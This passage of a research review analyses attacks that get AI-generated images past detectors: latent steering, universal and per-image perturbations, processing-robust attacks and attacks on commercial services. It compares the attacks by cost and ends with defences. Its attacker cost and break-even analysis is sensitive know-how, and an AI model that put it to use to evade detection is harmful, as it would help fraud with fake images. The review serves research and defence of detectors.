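The only adaptation of PolyJuice by another group failed. In *Pulling The REINS*, Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tried to stop video generators from producing violent or sexual content. They used a classifier to label 500 generated videos as safe or unsafe, computed a direction for each generation step as PolyJuice does, and added these directions to the latent during the first half of generation. They tested eight steering strengths, from 0.5 to 100, on one generator, Wan2.1-1.3B.

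Steering the latent at strengths of 5 or less made no visible difference, and at 25 or more the videos turned into noise or a single colour. At 10, 49% of videos were safe, compared with 52% without steering, and an automatic judge rated the steered video's visual quality higher in only 12.5% of comparisons. The paper's own method, REINS, adds a direction to the generator's internal activations instead of to the latent, and it raised the share of safe videos to 72%.

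Kundu and colleagues conclude that the latent has no simple direction for safety. They think the computed direction mostly follows low-level pixel statistics, so adding it changes those statistics without changing what the video shows. If they are right, this doesn't count against PolyJuice's results on images, because whether a video is violent depends on its content, while a detector may well respond to low-level statistics or overall colour. In that case, a direction that tracks them is what an attacker needs.

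The experiment also had only 500 videos, whereas PolyJuice computed each direction from 40,000 images, 20,000 missed and 20,000 caught. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the error in each value was about nine times as large, relative to how much that value varies between samples. A video latent also has many more values, because it covers several frames. Most of the direction could therefore have been noise, in which case a stronger push along it would ruin the video before the useful part had any effect. REINS succeeded with the same 500 videos, but that doesn't rule this out, because REINS had to estimate only a few thousand values.

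The two studies also chose their settings differently, which bears more directly on the claim that PolyJuice is universal. Kundu and colleagues used one strength and one range of steps for all videos, while Dehdashtian and colleagues searched for both separately for each caption. The video result may partly reflect the lack of that search. Running PolyJuice on images with the same settings for every caption would show how much it depends on the search.

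## Do the attacks survive compression, resizing and a change of detector?

Compression and resizing weaken most perturbation attacks, but an attacker who prepares for them can keep much of the effect. In the most detailed test, moderate processing removed about half of a universal perturbation's effect and about a sixth of the most robust per-image attack's effect. Steered images might keep more of their effect, but the PolyJuice paper does not test this.

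### What sharing does to an image

Social media platforms often shrink and recompress the pictures people upload. JPEG compression divides a picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, represents each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the fine ones most heavily. *FAIR* (2026), a paper on training detectors, compares JPEG compression to a filter that removes the finest texture. Shrinking a picture has a similar effect because it averages neighbouring pixels.

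Suppose an attack brightens and darkens alternate pixels by 8, in a checkerboard pattern. Halving the picture's width and height averages each square of four pixels into one, so the two brighter pixels cancel out the two darker ones, removing the attack. If the attack had darkened every pixel by 8 instead, the smaller picture would still be darker by 8.

Steering might survive compression better than per-image perturbations, since steered images are often darker or warmer in colour overall, and compression changes neither property much. This is only a hypothesis, because Dehdashtian and colleagues report no test on compressed copies. If the detectors respond to finer changes instead, processing could remove those changes. Dehdashtian and colleagues also don't report whether a direction computed for one detector works on another.

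The closest evidence comes from *TIGA*, which reports that its attack stays effective after common kinds of post-processing. But TIGA is a per-image attack tested on faces, and unlike PolyJuice, it is designed to reduce fine detail.

### Processing also weakens detectors

A test of steering would have to compress unsteered images too, because compression alone can make a detector less accurate. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) measured this effect on 20 test sets without any attack. When JPEG quality fell from 100 to 30, balanced accuracy (the average of a detector's accuracy on real and on fake images) fell from 74.7% to 64.8% for UnivFD and from 91.3% to 74.7% for GAPL. The paper's own detector, CuRe, lost only 2.4 points, falling to 90.4%. These averages don't show whether the detectors missed more fakes or raised more false alarms.

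Compression can therefore help either the attacker or the detector. When Demchenko and colleagues lightly compressed their perturbed images, the reconstruction-based detectors did slightly better, because compression damaged the perturbations. Heavier compression hurt the detectors more than it helped them. The detectors generally still misclassified perturbed fakes when both the fakes and the photographs they were compared with had been processed.

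### Five attacks at three levels of processing

Mavali and colleagues, at the CISPA research centre and Ruhr University Bochum, ran the fullest comparison. Their four detectors were UnivFD and DRCT-CLIP, which share the same CLIP encoder, and Corvi and DRCT-ConvB, which are convolutional networks. Half of the 1,500 test images were real. The fakes came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, GPT-4o and Chameleon, a collection of AI-generated pictures that people had mistaken for real ones.

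Each attack had a pixel budget of 8/255 and no access to the target's weights:

- PGD computed a perturbation for each image on one surrogate detector.
- The ensemble attack did the same with the three detectors other than the target.
- The diverse input attack added random resizing to the ensemble attack, so that the perturbation would not depend on exact pixel positions.
- The universal attack used the same three surrogates to compute one pattern for all fakes and another for all photographs.
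- The query attack used no surrogate and estimated the gradient from up to 500 queries to the target.

Mavali and colleagues then processed the images at two levels. The medium level, which they consider closest to ordinary social media processing, combines moderate shrinking with JPEG compression at quality 50. The high level combines blur, stronger shrinking, compression at quality 20 and added noise to represent extreme or repeated processing.

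The table gives the AUC averaged over the four detectors and three sets of images. A lower AUC means a more effective attack.

| Attack | No processing | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.666 |
| PGD, one surrogate | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.565 |
| Ensemble | 0.140 | 0.427 | 0.540 |
| Diverse input | 0.020 | 0.087 | 0.435 |
| Universal | 0.368 | 0.554 | 0.551 |
| Query | 0.649 | 0.645 | 0.571 |

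The paper contains two conflicting sets of results. For the universal attack without processing, the summary table gives an average AUC of 0.076, while the text and the breakdown by dataset give 0.368. The attack figures above are averages of the per-dataset results. Only the summary table gives results for processed images that were not attacked.

### How the universal perturbation compares

The ensemble attack is the fairest per-image attack to compare with the universal one, because both used the same surrogates and neither was designed to withstand resizing. Without processing, detection AUC was 0.23 lower under the ensemble attack than under the universal one. The gap shrank to 0.13 at the medium processing level and 0.01 at the high level. The universal attack did better than PGD without processing, but it used three surrogates and PGD used only one.

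Mavali and colleagues call the universal attack the most fragile of the five, but the averages in the table support this only weakly. The universal attack lowered the AUC by 0.51 without processing and by 0.25 with medium processing, compared with unattacked images processed in the same way. The ensemble attack's effect also halved, from 0.74 to 0.37. In the conflicting summary table, the universal attack again loses half its effect, but the ensemble attack loses only about a quarter.

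The two sets of figures agree for UnivFD, so those results are more trustworthy, and they support the claim. Medium processing raised UnivFD's AUC under the universal attack from 0.286 to 0.794, not far below the 0.895 it reached on unattacked images. The AUC rose only from 0.000 to 0.515 under the ensemble attack and from 0.001 to 0.060 under the diverse input attack.

The results at the high processing level are harder to interpret. UnivFD's AUC was about 0.70 or less under every attack, even the weakest, compared with 0.897 on unattacked images. Yet heavy blur and compression should remove more of a weak perturbation than medium processing does. One possible explanation is that the unattacked images were processed less heavily than the attacked ones.

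The effects of coarser changes do not reliably survive processing better than those of finer changes. De Rosa and colleagues found that perturbations against convolutional detectors consist mostly of finer detail than those against CLIP-based detectors, so processing should damage them more, but here it damaged them less. PGD perturbations computed on Corvi cut DRCT-ConvB's AUC to 0.007, and medium processing raised it only to 0.055. Perturbations computed on DRCT-CLIP cut UnivFD's AUC to 0.180, but processing raised it to 0.615. This is a reason to be cautious about using coarseness to predict whether steering's effects will survive.

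### Preparing for the processing

The diverse input attack differs from the ensemble attack only in adding random resizing, which lowered the AUC at the medium level from 0.427 to 0.087. Resizing evidently helped against compression too, although the attack was not designed to withstand compression. However, it also made the perturbation more visible. The average structural similarity to the original was 0.87 with the diverse input attack, 0.92 with the ensemble attack and 0.88 with the universal pattern.

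An attacker can also simulate the whole upload process. Budhkar and colleagues did this for both per-image and universal perturbations by minimising the average score over random processing steps:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[f(t(x+\delta))\big].$$

Here $t$ is a random combination of resizing, compression and screenshot-like distortion, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the range of combinations the attacker expects. They wrote the objective with a loss function in place of the score. A perturbation that works only on the unprocessed file gains little under this objective, so the search favours one that still works after processing.

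The universal perturbation that Budhkar and colleagues computed still got about a third of the fakes past the detector, so a shared pattern need not be as fragile as the one Mavali and colleagues tested. But the Budhkar study gives no results for a perturbation computed without the simulation, so it can't show how much the simulation helped. In a separate check of sampling error, the study reports that 35.6% of fakes passed, without saying whether the attack was per-image or universal. This adds to the doubts about its 78% figure for per-image attacks.

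### RAID: how far do precomputed attacks transfer?

Testing a new detector against attacks normally takes expertise and computing time, so Eddoubi and colleagues built the RAID dataset to let developers run a first test on already perturbed images. They started with 4,800 real images and generated a fake version of each with each of four text-to-image models, for 24,000 images in all. They then used PGD to perturb every image at three budgets (8/255, 16/255 and 32/255), which produced the 72,000 adversarial images used in the published experiments. The latest version of RAID adds two more sets of the same size, made with other attack algorithms, for a total of 216,000 adversarial images.

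Each perturbation targets seven detectors at once by maximising their average error. Four of the seven needed retraining first because the published versions did poorly on these images even without an attack. Wang and colleagues' network, for example, had an AUC of 0.46 before retraining and 0.99 afterwards.

Eddoubi and colleagues then tested nine detectors that had not been used to make the images. They built four of these by adding a linear layer to an existing image encoder (ViT-Tiny, CoDE and two versions of DINOv2). Other groups had trained the remaining five.

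| Detector | AUC, unperturbed | AUC, RAID at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| CoDE | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| D³ | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 |

The AUC fell by between 13% and 81% of its original value. This is weaker transfer than in the earlier experiment, where Eddoubi and colleagues left out one of the seven detectors at a time and its AUC fell by 55% to 98%. The likely reason is that the detector they left out usually had close relatives among the other six. Three of the seven use CLIP, for example. The tests by Mavali and colleagues have the same limitation, since an attack on UnivFD could use DRCT-CLIP as a surrogate. An attacker who knows nothing about the target should expect results closer to those in the table. (Tricker's transfer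 to unfamiliar detectors was uneven too.)

It isn't clear that the attack transferred to the DINOv2 detectors, because random noise might have done as much harm. The attack lowered these detectors' AUC by 13% to 15%, while noise lowered the AUC of the seven original detectors by 10% to 16%, depending on the budget. Eddoubi and colleagues don't report the effect of noise on the DINOv2 detectors.

Eddoubi and colleagues recommend RAID as a way to show that a detector is not robust. A good result would not prove robustness, because an attack designed for that detector could still succeed. They also did not design the perturbations to survive processing. Saving the images as PNG files, which lose no detail beyond rounding, changed the AUC by at most 0.01.

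### A commercial detector under attack

Mavali and colleagues also attacked HIVE, a commercial detector whose design is not public. They used the diverse input attack with all four of their detectors as surrogates and uploaded 200 images to HIVE's free web page. HIVE was far more accurate than the research detectors on unattacked images, with an average AUC of 0.989. The attack cut this to 0.868 at a budget of 4/255 and 0.766 at 8/255. The company behind HIVE confirmed the results.

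For a forger, the attack was less useful than these averages suggest, because part of the drop came from real photographs that the attack made look fake. At its recommended threshold, HIVE still caught 72% of the fake Chameleon images at 4/255 and 82% at 8/255. Mavali and colleagues suspect that the larger perturbation hid fewer fakes because strong noise itself makes high-resolution pictures look synthetic. But if half of the 100 Chameleon images were fakes, the difference is only five images. The study doesn't report HIVE's results for the universal perturbation or for processed images.

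### Meta's tool reads a watermark

Cropping alone can defeat a deployed detector. In a Reuters analysis, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped*, Vyas and Davis (2026) tested a preview tool that Meta had released with its image generator, Muse Image. The tool recognised all 40 images they generated, but missed 55% of the copies cropped to between a third and a half of the original size. With 40 images, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Yildirim (2026), in *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds*, reverses the result and gives 55% as the share that the tool identified.

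Meta's tool searches for Content Seal, an invisible watermark that Muse Image puts into every picture. It does not judge whether a picture looks AI-generated. Meta had claimed that the watermark would survive cropping, but told Reuters that heavy cropping may remove it. The test therefore shows a weakness of one watermark and is not evidence about the detectors in the attack studies. The tool also could not recognise a steered image from an open generator such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, because that image would never have had Meta's watermark.

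### Simple edits against seven commercial services

The widest test of commercial detectors is *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), by the cryptography company Succinct Labs. The paper recommends cryptographic proof of where a picture came from instead of better detectors. It does not mention that Succinct Labs has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But the company registered its main hypothesis in advance and published its images and detector scores, so others can check the measurements.

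The dataset, AdversIm, focuses on fraud and includes 1,563 authentic images and 7,815 synthetic ones from five recent generators. Some synthetic images are entirely generated, while others are real photographs that a generator altered, for example by adding damage to a car or doubling the prices on a receipt. On unedited files, the services caught between 36.2% (Winston AI) and 95.3% (TruthScan) of the synthetic images.

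Succinct Labs then applied a fixed series of ordinary edits, including slight rotation, cropping, blur, noise and compression, in a mild and a strong version. It did not optimise the edits against any detector, but they resemble a universal attack in that the same series is applied to every image. Among the three best services, TruthScan's detection rate fell from 98% to 36%, Resemble's from 90% to 11%, and AI or Not's from 90% to 13%. These figures are probably for images from xAI's Grok, because TruthScan remained usable on Gemini's images even after the strong edits.

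The test favours the attacker in two ways. Succinct Labs edited only images from Grok and Gemini, the two generators whose pictures the services had caught least often. It also left the authentic photographs unedited. The edits are a real attack if they lower the scores of fakes but not those of photographs. If they lower both, an operator could recover some of the lost detections by recalibrating the threshold for heavily edited pictures.

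## What does each kind of attack cost?

If any picture that fits the prompt will do, the attack that takes the least work is often to generate another one. Steering makes each attempt more likely to succeed, but Dehdashtian and colleagues first had to label tens of thousands of images. Against the detector UFD, that labelling would save work overall only after about 24,000 accepted pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, or 140,000 from FLUX-dev. An attacker who needs one particular picture to pass has to perturb it, which can take less than a tenth of a second with access to the detector's weights.

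### A fixed cost and a cost per image

Let $F$ be what an attacker pays once and $c$ what they pay for each picture that passes. The total for $n$ pictures is $F + cn$. If attack A has a fixed cost and attack B has none but costs more per picture, A becomes cheaper after

$$n^* = \frac{F}{c_B - c_A}$$

pictures. Awad and colleagues used this formula to compare their trained network, Tricker, with per-image attacks.

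Computing time and detector queries need to be counted separately, because a universal attack can start saving one, compared with per-image attacks, after far fewer images than the other. Making more images doesn't change whether the attacker has the detector's weights.

The table covers the four kinds of attack, with retrying as a baseline. Here $p$ is the share of unmodified fakes that pass.

| Attack | Paid once | Paid for each picture | Access needed |
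|---|---|---|---|
| Generate again | Nothing | $1/p$ images and $1/p$ queries on average | Hard labels |
| Per-image perturbation | Nothing, or the cost of a surrogate | Under 0.1 s (Carlini and Farid) to 15.8 s (MIG on D³); no queries | Weights of the detector or a surrogate |
| Shared patch or trained network | 5,000 images for the patch; 4,000 images and about 2.5 hours of training for Tricker | Almost nothing for the patch, 13 ms for Tricker; no queries | Weights of the detector or a surrogate |
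| Guided generation (TIGA) | Three surrogates, each trained on 12,000 images | One guided generation and 1,000 queries | Scores, and control of the generator |
| Steering (PolyJuice) | 20,000 caught and 20,000 missed fakes for each generator-detector pair | At least one image, and a query to check it | Hard labels, and control of the generator |

Attacks that use gradients take little time. In *Where Detectors Fail*, generating 20,000 ordinary images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 took about 20 hours on one graphics card, or 3.6 seconds per image. Carlini and Farid's perturbation took less than a thirtieth of that time per image, although they attacked a smaller, older detector on different hardware. Even MIG, which took 15.8 seconds on D³, needed only about as long as generating four images.

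Generating the 20,000 images took 20 hours without an attack and 25 hours with a universal attack, which fine-tuned the generator against a detector as it made the images. The attack therefore added about five hours.

An attacker without the detector's weights may have to train a surrogate detector. Carlini and Farid trained theirs on either half a million or a million generated images (their paper gives both figures). A GAN produced each image in a single pass, which took little compute. Today an attacker can often download a public detector instead and avoid almost all of this one-time work.

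Generating training images can also take longer than the training. At 3.6 seconds each, Tricker's 4,000 images would take four hours. Including that time raises Tricker's break-even point against MIG on D³ from 608 images to about 1,520. An attacker who already has enough fake images can skip this step.

### The cost of simply trying again

If each attempt passes independently with probability $p$, an attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average to get one image accepted. UFD missed 12.8% of unsteered images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 at 256 pixels, which gives an average of 7.8 attempts. It missed 80.6% of the steered ones, which gives 1.24. For FLUX-dev, the average is already 1.48 without steering, so steering reduces it only slightly, to 1.04.

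Ordinary edits can further reduce the average number of attempts needed to get a fake past a detector. Awad and colleagues found that JPEG compression alone, at quality 75, cut the average recall of their four detectors from 90.4% to 55.1%. For a detector with exactly these rates, the average would fall from 10.4 attempts to 2.2. Carlini and Farid say that resizing, cropping or recompression often lowers recall by more than ten percentage points. A drop from 90% to 80% would cut the average from ten attempts to five.

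Retrying can also take fewer queries than TIGA, which sends the target detector 1,000 per picture. On average, it takes fewer whenever the detector misses more than one fake in 1,000. *TIGA* doesn't compare the two methods. Its target detectors were all over 95% accurate. If one of them missed 2% of fakes, an attacker would need to generate about 50 new faces on average from the same layout and description, with one query for each.

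TIGA can use fewer queries by searching at only some of the generation steps. Searching at every second step would halve the number to 500 but weaken the attack somewhat. Retrying would still need fewer queries if the detector missed more than one fake in 500.

### When does steering pay for itself?

To collect 20,000 missed fakes at a miss rate of 12.8%, an attacker has to generate and label about 156,000 images. Each accepted picture then takes 1.24 attempts instead of 7.8, or 6.57 fewer, so the attacker breaks even after about 24,000 accepted pictures (156,000 / 6.57).

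UFD catches only 32.4% of FLUX-dev fakes, so collecting 20,000 caught fakes requires generating about 62,000 images. That is fewer upfront images than Stable Diffusion 3.5 requires, but steering saves only 0.44 attempts per picture, so the attack breaks even at about 140,000 pictures.

The table gives the same calculation for all six pairs at 256 pixels.

| Generator and detector | Attempts, unsteered | Attempts, steered | Images to generate first | Break-even, in accepted pictures |
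|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, UFD | 7.81 | 1.24 | 156,000 | 24,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, RINE | 6.54 | 1.00 | 131,000 | 24,000 |
| FLUX-dev, UFD | 1.48 | 1.04 | 62,000 | 140,000 |
| FLUX-dev, RINE | 1.91 | 1.23 | 42,000 | 62,000 |
| FLUX-schnell, UFD | 1.62 | 1.20 | 52,000 | 124,000 |
| FLUX-schnell, RINE | 2.20 | 1.36 | 44,000 | 52,000 |

No improvement in steering could bring the break-even point below 20,000 under these assumptions. If misses are scarcer than catches, the attacker needs $m$ missed fakes, and steering raises the success rate from $p$ to $s$, then

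$$n^* = \frac{m/p}{1/p - 1/s} = m\,\frac{s}{s-p},$$

which is always more than $m$. The reason is simple: by the time the attacker has collected 20,000 missed fakes, they already have 20,000 pictures that pass. If those pictures are of the kind they wanted, the collection has cost them nothing extra, and steering is cheaper from the next picture onwards. The figure of 24,000 treats them as worthless, which is reasonable for someone who wants portraits but has generated everyday scenes from COCO captions.

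Collecting misses takes more images when the detector is more accurate. At a miss rate of 1%, 20,000 misses would take two million images. The break-even point would barely move, though, because retrying would also take more attempts, at 100 per picture.

An attacker doesn't have to repeat all of the setup for a second detector, or for the same detector after an update. If they kept the images, they only need to query the new detector to label them again. If it misses fewer of the images, they will also need more images.

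### The hardware

Dehdashtian and colleagues used eight RTX A6000 graphics cards with 48 GB of memory each. They report that image generation was the bottleneck and that PolyJuice itself added negligible work. Generation used about 36 GB of memory at the highest resolution. Retrying with the same generator at that resolution would need the same amount, so the memory requirement comes mainly from running the generator.

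The paper doesn't report how long the collection took. At 3.6 seconds per image, 156,000 images would take about 156 hours on one card, or 20 hours on eight. This estimate is rough because the 3.6-second figure comes from an older, smaller generator at a different resolution.

### What the calculation leaves out

The steered rates almost certainly include a search for the best settings for each caption, so 1.24 attempts is too low. The published results don't give the actual average, but suppose the search stopped after ten attempts. Even if every successful caption passed at the first attempt, the 19.4% of captions that never passed would use ten images each. That comes to at least 3.4 images per accepted picture, which would raise the break-even point for Stable Diffusion 3.5 against UFD to at least 35,000. For FLUX-dev, it would be at least 650,000. If the search took more than 1.48 images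 per accepted FLUX-dev picture, steering would never break even.

Attempts aren't fully independent, because some prompts are harder than others. UFD missed 10.0% of unsteered vehicle pictures and 18.2% of furniture pictures, so getting one past it takes an average of 10 attempts for a vehicle and 5.5 for a piece of furniture. If half of all prompts passed 20% of the time and the other half 5.6%, the average pass rate would still be 12.8%, but an attacker who needed one passing picture for every prompt would make an average of 11.4 attempts per prompt, not 7.8. An attacker who can use any picture that passes can concentrate on the easy prompts.

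Steering compares better with retrying at high resolution, at least on computing time, because an attacker can compute the directions from small images and use them on large ones, while every retry requires generating another large image. At 1024 pixels, steering Stable Diffusion 3.5 against UFD saves only 0.61 attempts per accepted picture, so an attacker needs about 254,000 pictures to break even on queries. But if generation time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, each large image takes 16 times as long as a small one, and the attacker breaks even on computing time after about 16,000 pictures.

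### Would fewer labelled images do?

The break-even point is proportional to the sample size. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 against UFD, it would be about 2,400 accepted pictures with 2,000 fakes in each group, and about 60 with 50. Dehdashtian and colleagues don't report results for smaller samples, so it's unclear from their paper whether 20,000 were necessary.

Research on language models suggests that an attacker may need few examples to find a steering direction. Researchers steer these models by adding a direction to their internal activations, often the difference between two averages, as in PolyJuice. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) studies reasoning models that often fail to finish their answers after developers remove some of the models' weights. In one test, steering raised the share of finished answers from 34.2% to between 52.9% and 57.6%, and 50 examples per class worked about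 as well as 100 or the full set.

Other results are less favourable. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that larger sets of examples improved steering and allowed it to be applied more strongly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that the direction stabilises with fewer examples when the individual differences point the same way. The number of examples needed therefore depends on how consistent the effect is, which has to be measured in each case.

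Image latents may need more examples because they contain more values to estimate. Let $d$ be the number of values in the latent and $m$ the number of fakes in each group. Let $D$ be the squared distance between the groups' true averages, divided by the variance of a single value. If the values vary independently and equally, the cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true one is roughly

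$$\cos\theta \approx \sqrt{\frac{D}{D + 2d/m}}.$$

A cosine of 1 means the estimate is perfect, and 0 means it is useless. Stable Diffusion 3.5's latent has 16,384 values at 256 pixels. If $D$ were 4, the cosine would be 0.84 with 20,000 fakes per group, 0.44 with 2,000 and 0.08 with 50. If $D$ were 100, 2,000 fakes per group would be plenty, giving a cosine of 0.93. The true $D$ is unknown, and neighbouring values in a real latent are related, so there are fewer independent values to estimate.

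PolyJuice offers only one hint about sample size, and it suggests that large samples matter. Directions computed at 512 pixels did worse than ones enlarged from a lower resolution. If estimation error is the reason, 20,000 fakes per group were too few at 512 pixels. A few thousand might still be enough at 256 pixels, but 50 seems optimistic.

### What do queries cost?

An attacker who runs a public detector on their own computer pays only for computing time, but a commercial service may charge for each query. *From Head to Tail* (2025), a paper on reconstructing faces from recognition models, gives a price of $0.001 or more per call for commercial face recognition. If a detector charged $0.001 per query and missed generated images as often as UFD does, collecting the data to steer Stable Diffusion 3.5 against it would cost about $156. TIGA would cost $1 per picture, and retrying would cost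 less than one cent.

On queries alone, steering would overtake TIGA after about 157 pictures, since 156,000 queries are what TIGA spends on 156. (The two attacks were tested on different generators and detectors, so this compares their designs rather than their results.)

Per-image pixel attacks that use only hard labels can take more queries. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that they generally need 10,000 to 50,000 to make a classifier give a chosen label. Starting one such attack from a pattern computed on a surrogate cut the average from 10,522 queries to 2,350, and half the images needed no more than 12. The classifiers in these tests name objects, and a detector with only two labels may be easier to fool.

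The risk of being noticed may matter more than the money. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a defence that looks for similar images among past queries. The defence detected query attacks after an average of 20 queries on one set of images and 45 on another. TIGA sends 20 variants of the same preview at every step, so such a defence might catch it early, though nobody has tested this. The images collected for steering are unrelated and would be harder to link, but their number could still attract attention. At 1,000 queries a day, collecting them would take five months.

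If an attacker can test a picture only by uploading it, the number of failed uploads also matters. Against UFD, retrying with Stable Diffusion 3.5 produces 6.8 failed uploads for each success, compared with 0.24 for steering at its published success rate. An attacker who loses an account with each failure would reach the break-even point sooner, provided they could label the training images somewhere else.

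### Which attack is cheapest?

To get one chosen picture past a detector, an attacker would use a per-image perturbation, because generating again produces a different picture and steering the generator works only while it is making one. If the attacker has the detector's weights, computing the perturbation takes seconds at most for most detectors. Without the weights, the attacker has to compute it on a surrogate model and transfer it to the detector. The best of the transferred attacks that Awad and colleagues tested succeeded 54.2% of the time on average.

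If any acceptable picture will do and the attacker can see the detector's labels but not its weights, the easiest attack is to keep generating pictures until one passes as real. This needs no preparation and works with closed commercial generators. A search like TIGA's saves queries only if the detector almost never misses a fake. An attacker who has the weights can save time by perturbing the first picture instead.

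The most efficient attack for large numbers of pictures depends on the attacker's access to the detector. If the attacker has the detector's weights, a shared pattern or a trained network takes the least work per picture, and Tricker takes less total work than the slower per-image attacks after several hundred to several thousand pictures. If the attacker sees only hard labels, steering becomes the most efficient attack for Stable Diffusion 3.5 somewhere above 24,000 pictures, unless a smaller sample is enough. For FLUX, retrying will probably remain more efficient at any realistic scale.

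Another alternative to steering for large numbers of images is to perturb each fake against a public surrogate detector and retry when it fails. At a success rate of 54.2%, this takes an average of 1.8 attempts per accepted image and requires no labelled images. But it can take far more attempts if the surrogate is a poor match for the target. With Tricker trained against GramNet and used on RINE, each accepted image would take about 27 attempts. Steering avoids this risk because it learns from the target's own labels.

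## What can the makers of detectors do?

Developers can train a detector on the images it misses, check incoming pictures for signs of tampering, and limit what an attacker learns from each query. Training on missed images has the most promising results, and in one study it raised a detector's average accuracy on other images from 63.5% to 78.1%. Recalibration, the simplest defence, is the only one with published results against freshly steered images, and most of those images still evaded detection.

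### Guarantees against small changes

Some defences come with a mathematical proof. In randomized smoothing, a detector classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the majority label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves how large a change this label can withstand. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of noisy copies get the majority label, then with two possible labels no change smaller than

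$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can reverse the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is its $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes.

If $\sigma$ is 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and 99% of the copies agree, then $R$ is 1.16. Darkening every value in a 256 by 256 pixel colour image by 8/255 is a change of size 13.9, about twelve times $R$, so the guarantee would not cover even this slight darkening.

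The guarantee means only that images close to a given image get the same label as it does, and that label may be wrong. This is the main problem, and a larger radius would not solve it. An unrestricted attack produces a new image with no original nearby. If the detector labels 99% of the noisy copies of a steered fake "real", the proof guarantees that small changes to the fake won't turn its label back to "fake". Song and colleagues exploited the same gap to defeat a certified classifier with generated digits.

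Researchers have since extended smoothing to other norms and to geometric transformations, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). These certificates still cover only changes to a given image. Each one also typically requires running the detector on tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies. At one millisecond per copy, 100,000 copies would take 100 seconds for a single upload.

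### Adversarial training

Adversarial training offers no proof, but it is among the most effective defences for ordinary classifiers. The developer attacks the training images at every step and trains the network to label them correctly anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, $L$ is the training loss, $y$ is the true label and $\theta$ stands for the detector's weights.

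Adversarial training usually fails for detectors of AI-generated images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, tried several versions of it on several detectors. After ordinary training on ProGAN images, CNNSpot, the GAN-era convolutional detector, labelled 99.9% of unaltered images correctly. After adversarial training, it got 50.6% right without an attack and 49.9% under PGD, which is no better than guessing. Its loss stayed near 0.69 (ln 2), the loss of a detector that gives every image a 50% chance of being fake. Cutting the perturbation budget used in training from 8/255 to 1/255 made no difference. Adversarial training did not cause the same collapse in a network learning to tell dogs from cats.

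Zhang and colleagues explain the collapse through mutual information, a measure of how much a detector's internal features $Z$ reveal about the true label $Y$. They split the information in an attacked image's features $\tilde{Z}$ into two parts,

$$I(\tilde{Z};Y) \approx I(Z;Y) + I(\Delta Z;Y\,|\,Z),$$

where $\Delta Z$ is the shift that the attack causes. Both parts stayed close to zero during training. But this describes the collapse more than it explains it. They estimate the first part as the entropy of the labels, which is $\ln 2$ for a balanced set, minus the loss on unaltered images. A loss stuck at $\ln 2$ therefore gives zero by definition.

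The cause may be that the evidence that an image is AI-generated is too faint. Carlini and Farid cut the AUC of the same detector design to 0.0005 by changing pixel values by at most 1/255. If changes that small can erase or forge the pattern a detector relies on, the detector has no reliable pattern to learn from adversarial training.

Not every detector collapses under adversarial training. UnivFD kept 95.5% accuracy on unaltered ProGAN images with one version of the training, though PGD still fooled the detector every time. Among reconstruction-based detectors, Jiang and colleagues found that DIRE collapsed for every generator, while LaRE² became modestly more robust and did noticeably better on some generators, including FLUX.

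A developer can also use an encoder that other researchers have already made more robust. Mavali and colleagues report that a simple defence considerably improved detectors' resistance to the strongest of their five black-box attacks. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the defence replaces UnivFD's CLIP encoder with a version fine-tuned on attacked images for general tasks. When they attacked this detector with full access to its weights, its accuracy on ProGAN images was 3.4% under PGD. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 81.0%, compared with 98.8% for the standard version. The defence may be worthwhile for an operator who keeps the weights secret, but it is of little use once they leak.

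### Reversing the labels of suspicious images

Zhang and colleagues propose leaving the detector as it is and correcting its answers. Their method, TRIM, has two steps.

1. It calculates the entropy of the detector's output, which is highest when the detector is undecided and close to zero when it is certain. White-box attacks tend to make a detector unnaturally certain, while black-box attacks tend to leave it undecided. If the entropy falls outside a normal range, TRIM assumes that an attack has succeeded and reverses the label.
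2. Otherwise, TRIM mirrors the image, and for some detectors also blurs and randomly crops it, then runs the detector again. If the two outputs differ too much, TRIM reverses the original label.

The table gives average accuracy over four detectors. The ordinary attacks include PGD and StealthDiffusion, and the adapted ones are designed to keep the entropy within the normal range.

| | ProGAN | GenImage |
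|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, without TRIM | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Unaltered images, with TRIM | 95.7% | 88.1% |
| Six ordinary attacks, without TRIM | 9.6% | 8.6% |
| Six ordinary attacks, with TRIM | 92.0% | 84.0% |
| Two adapted attacks, with TRIM | 85.3% | 75.4% |

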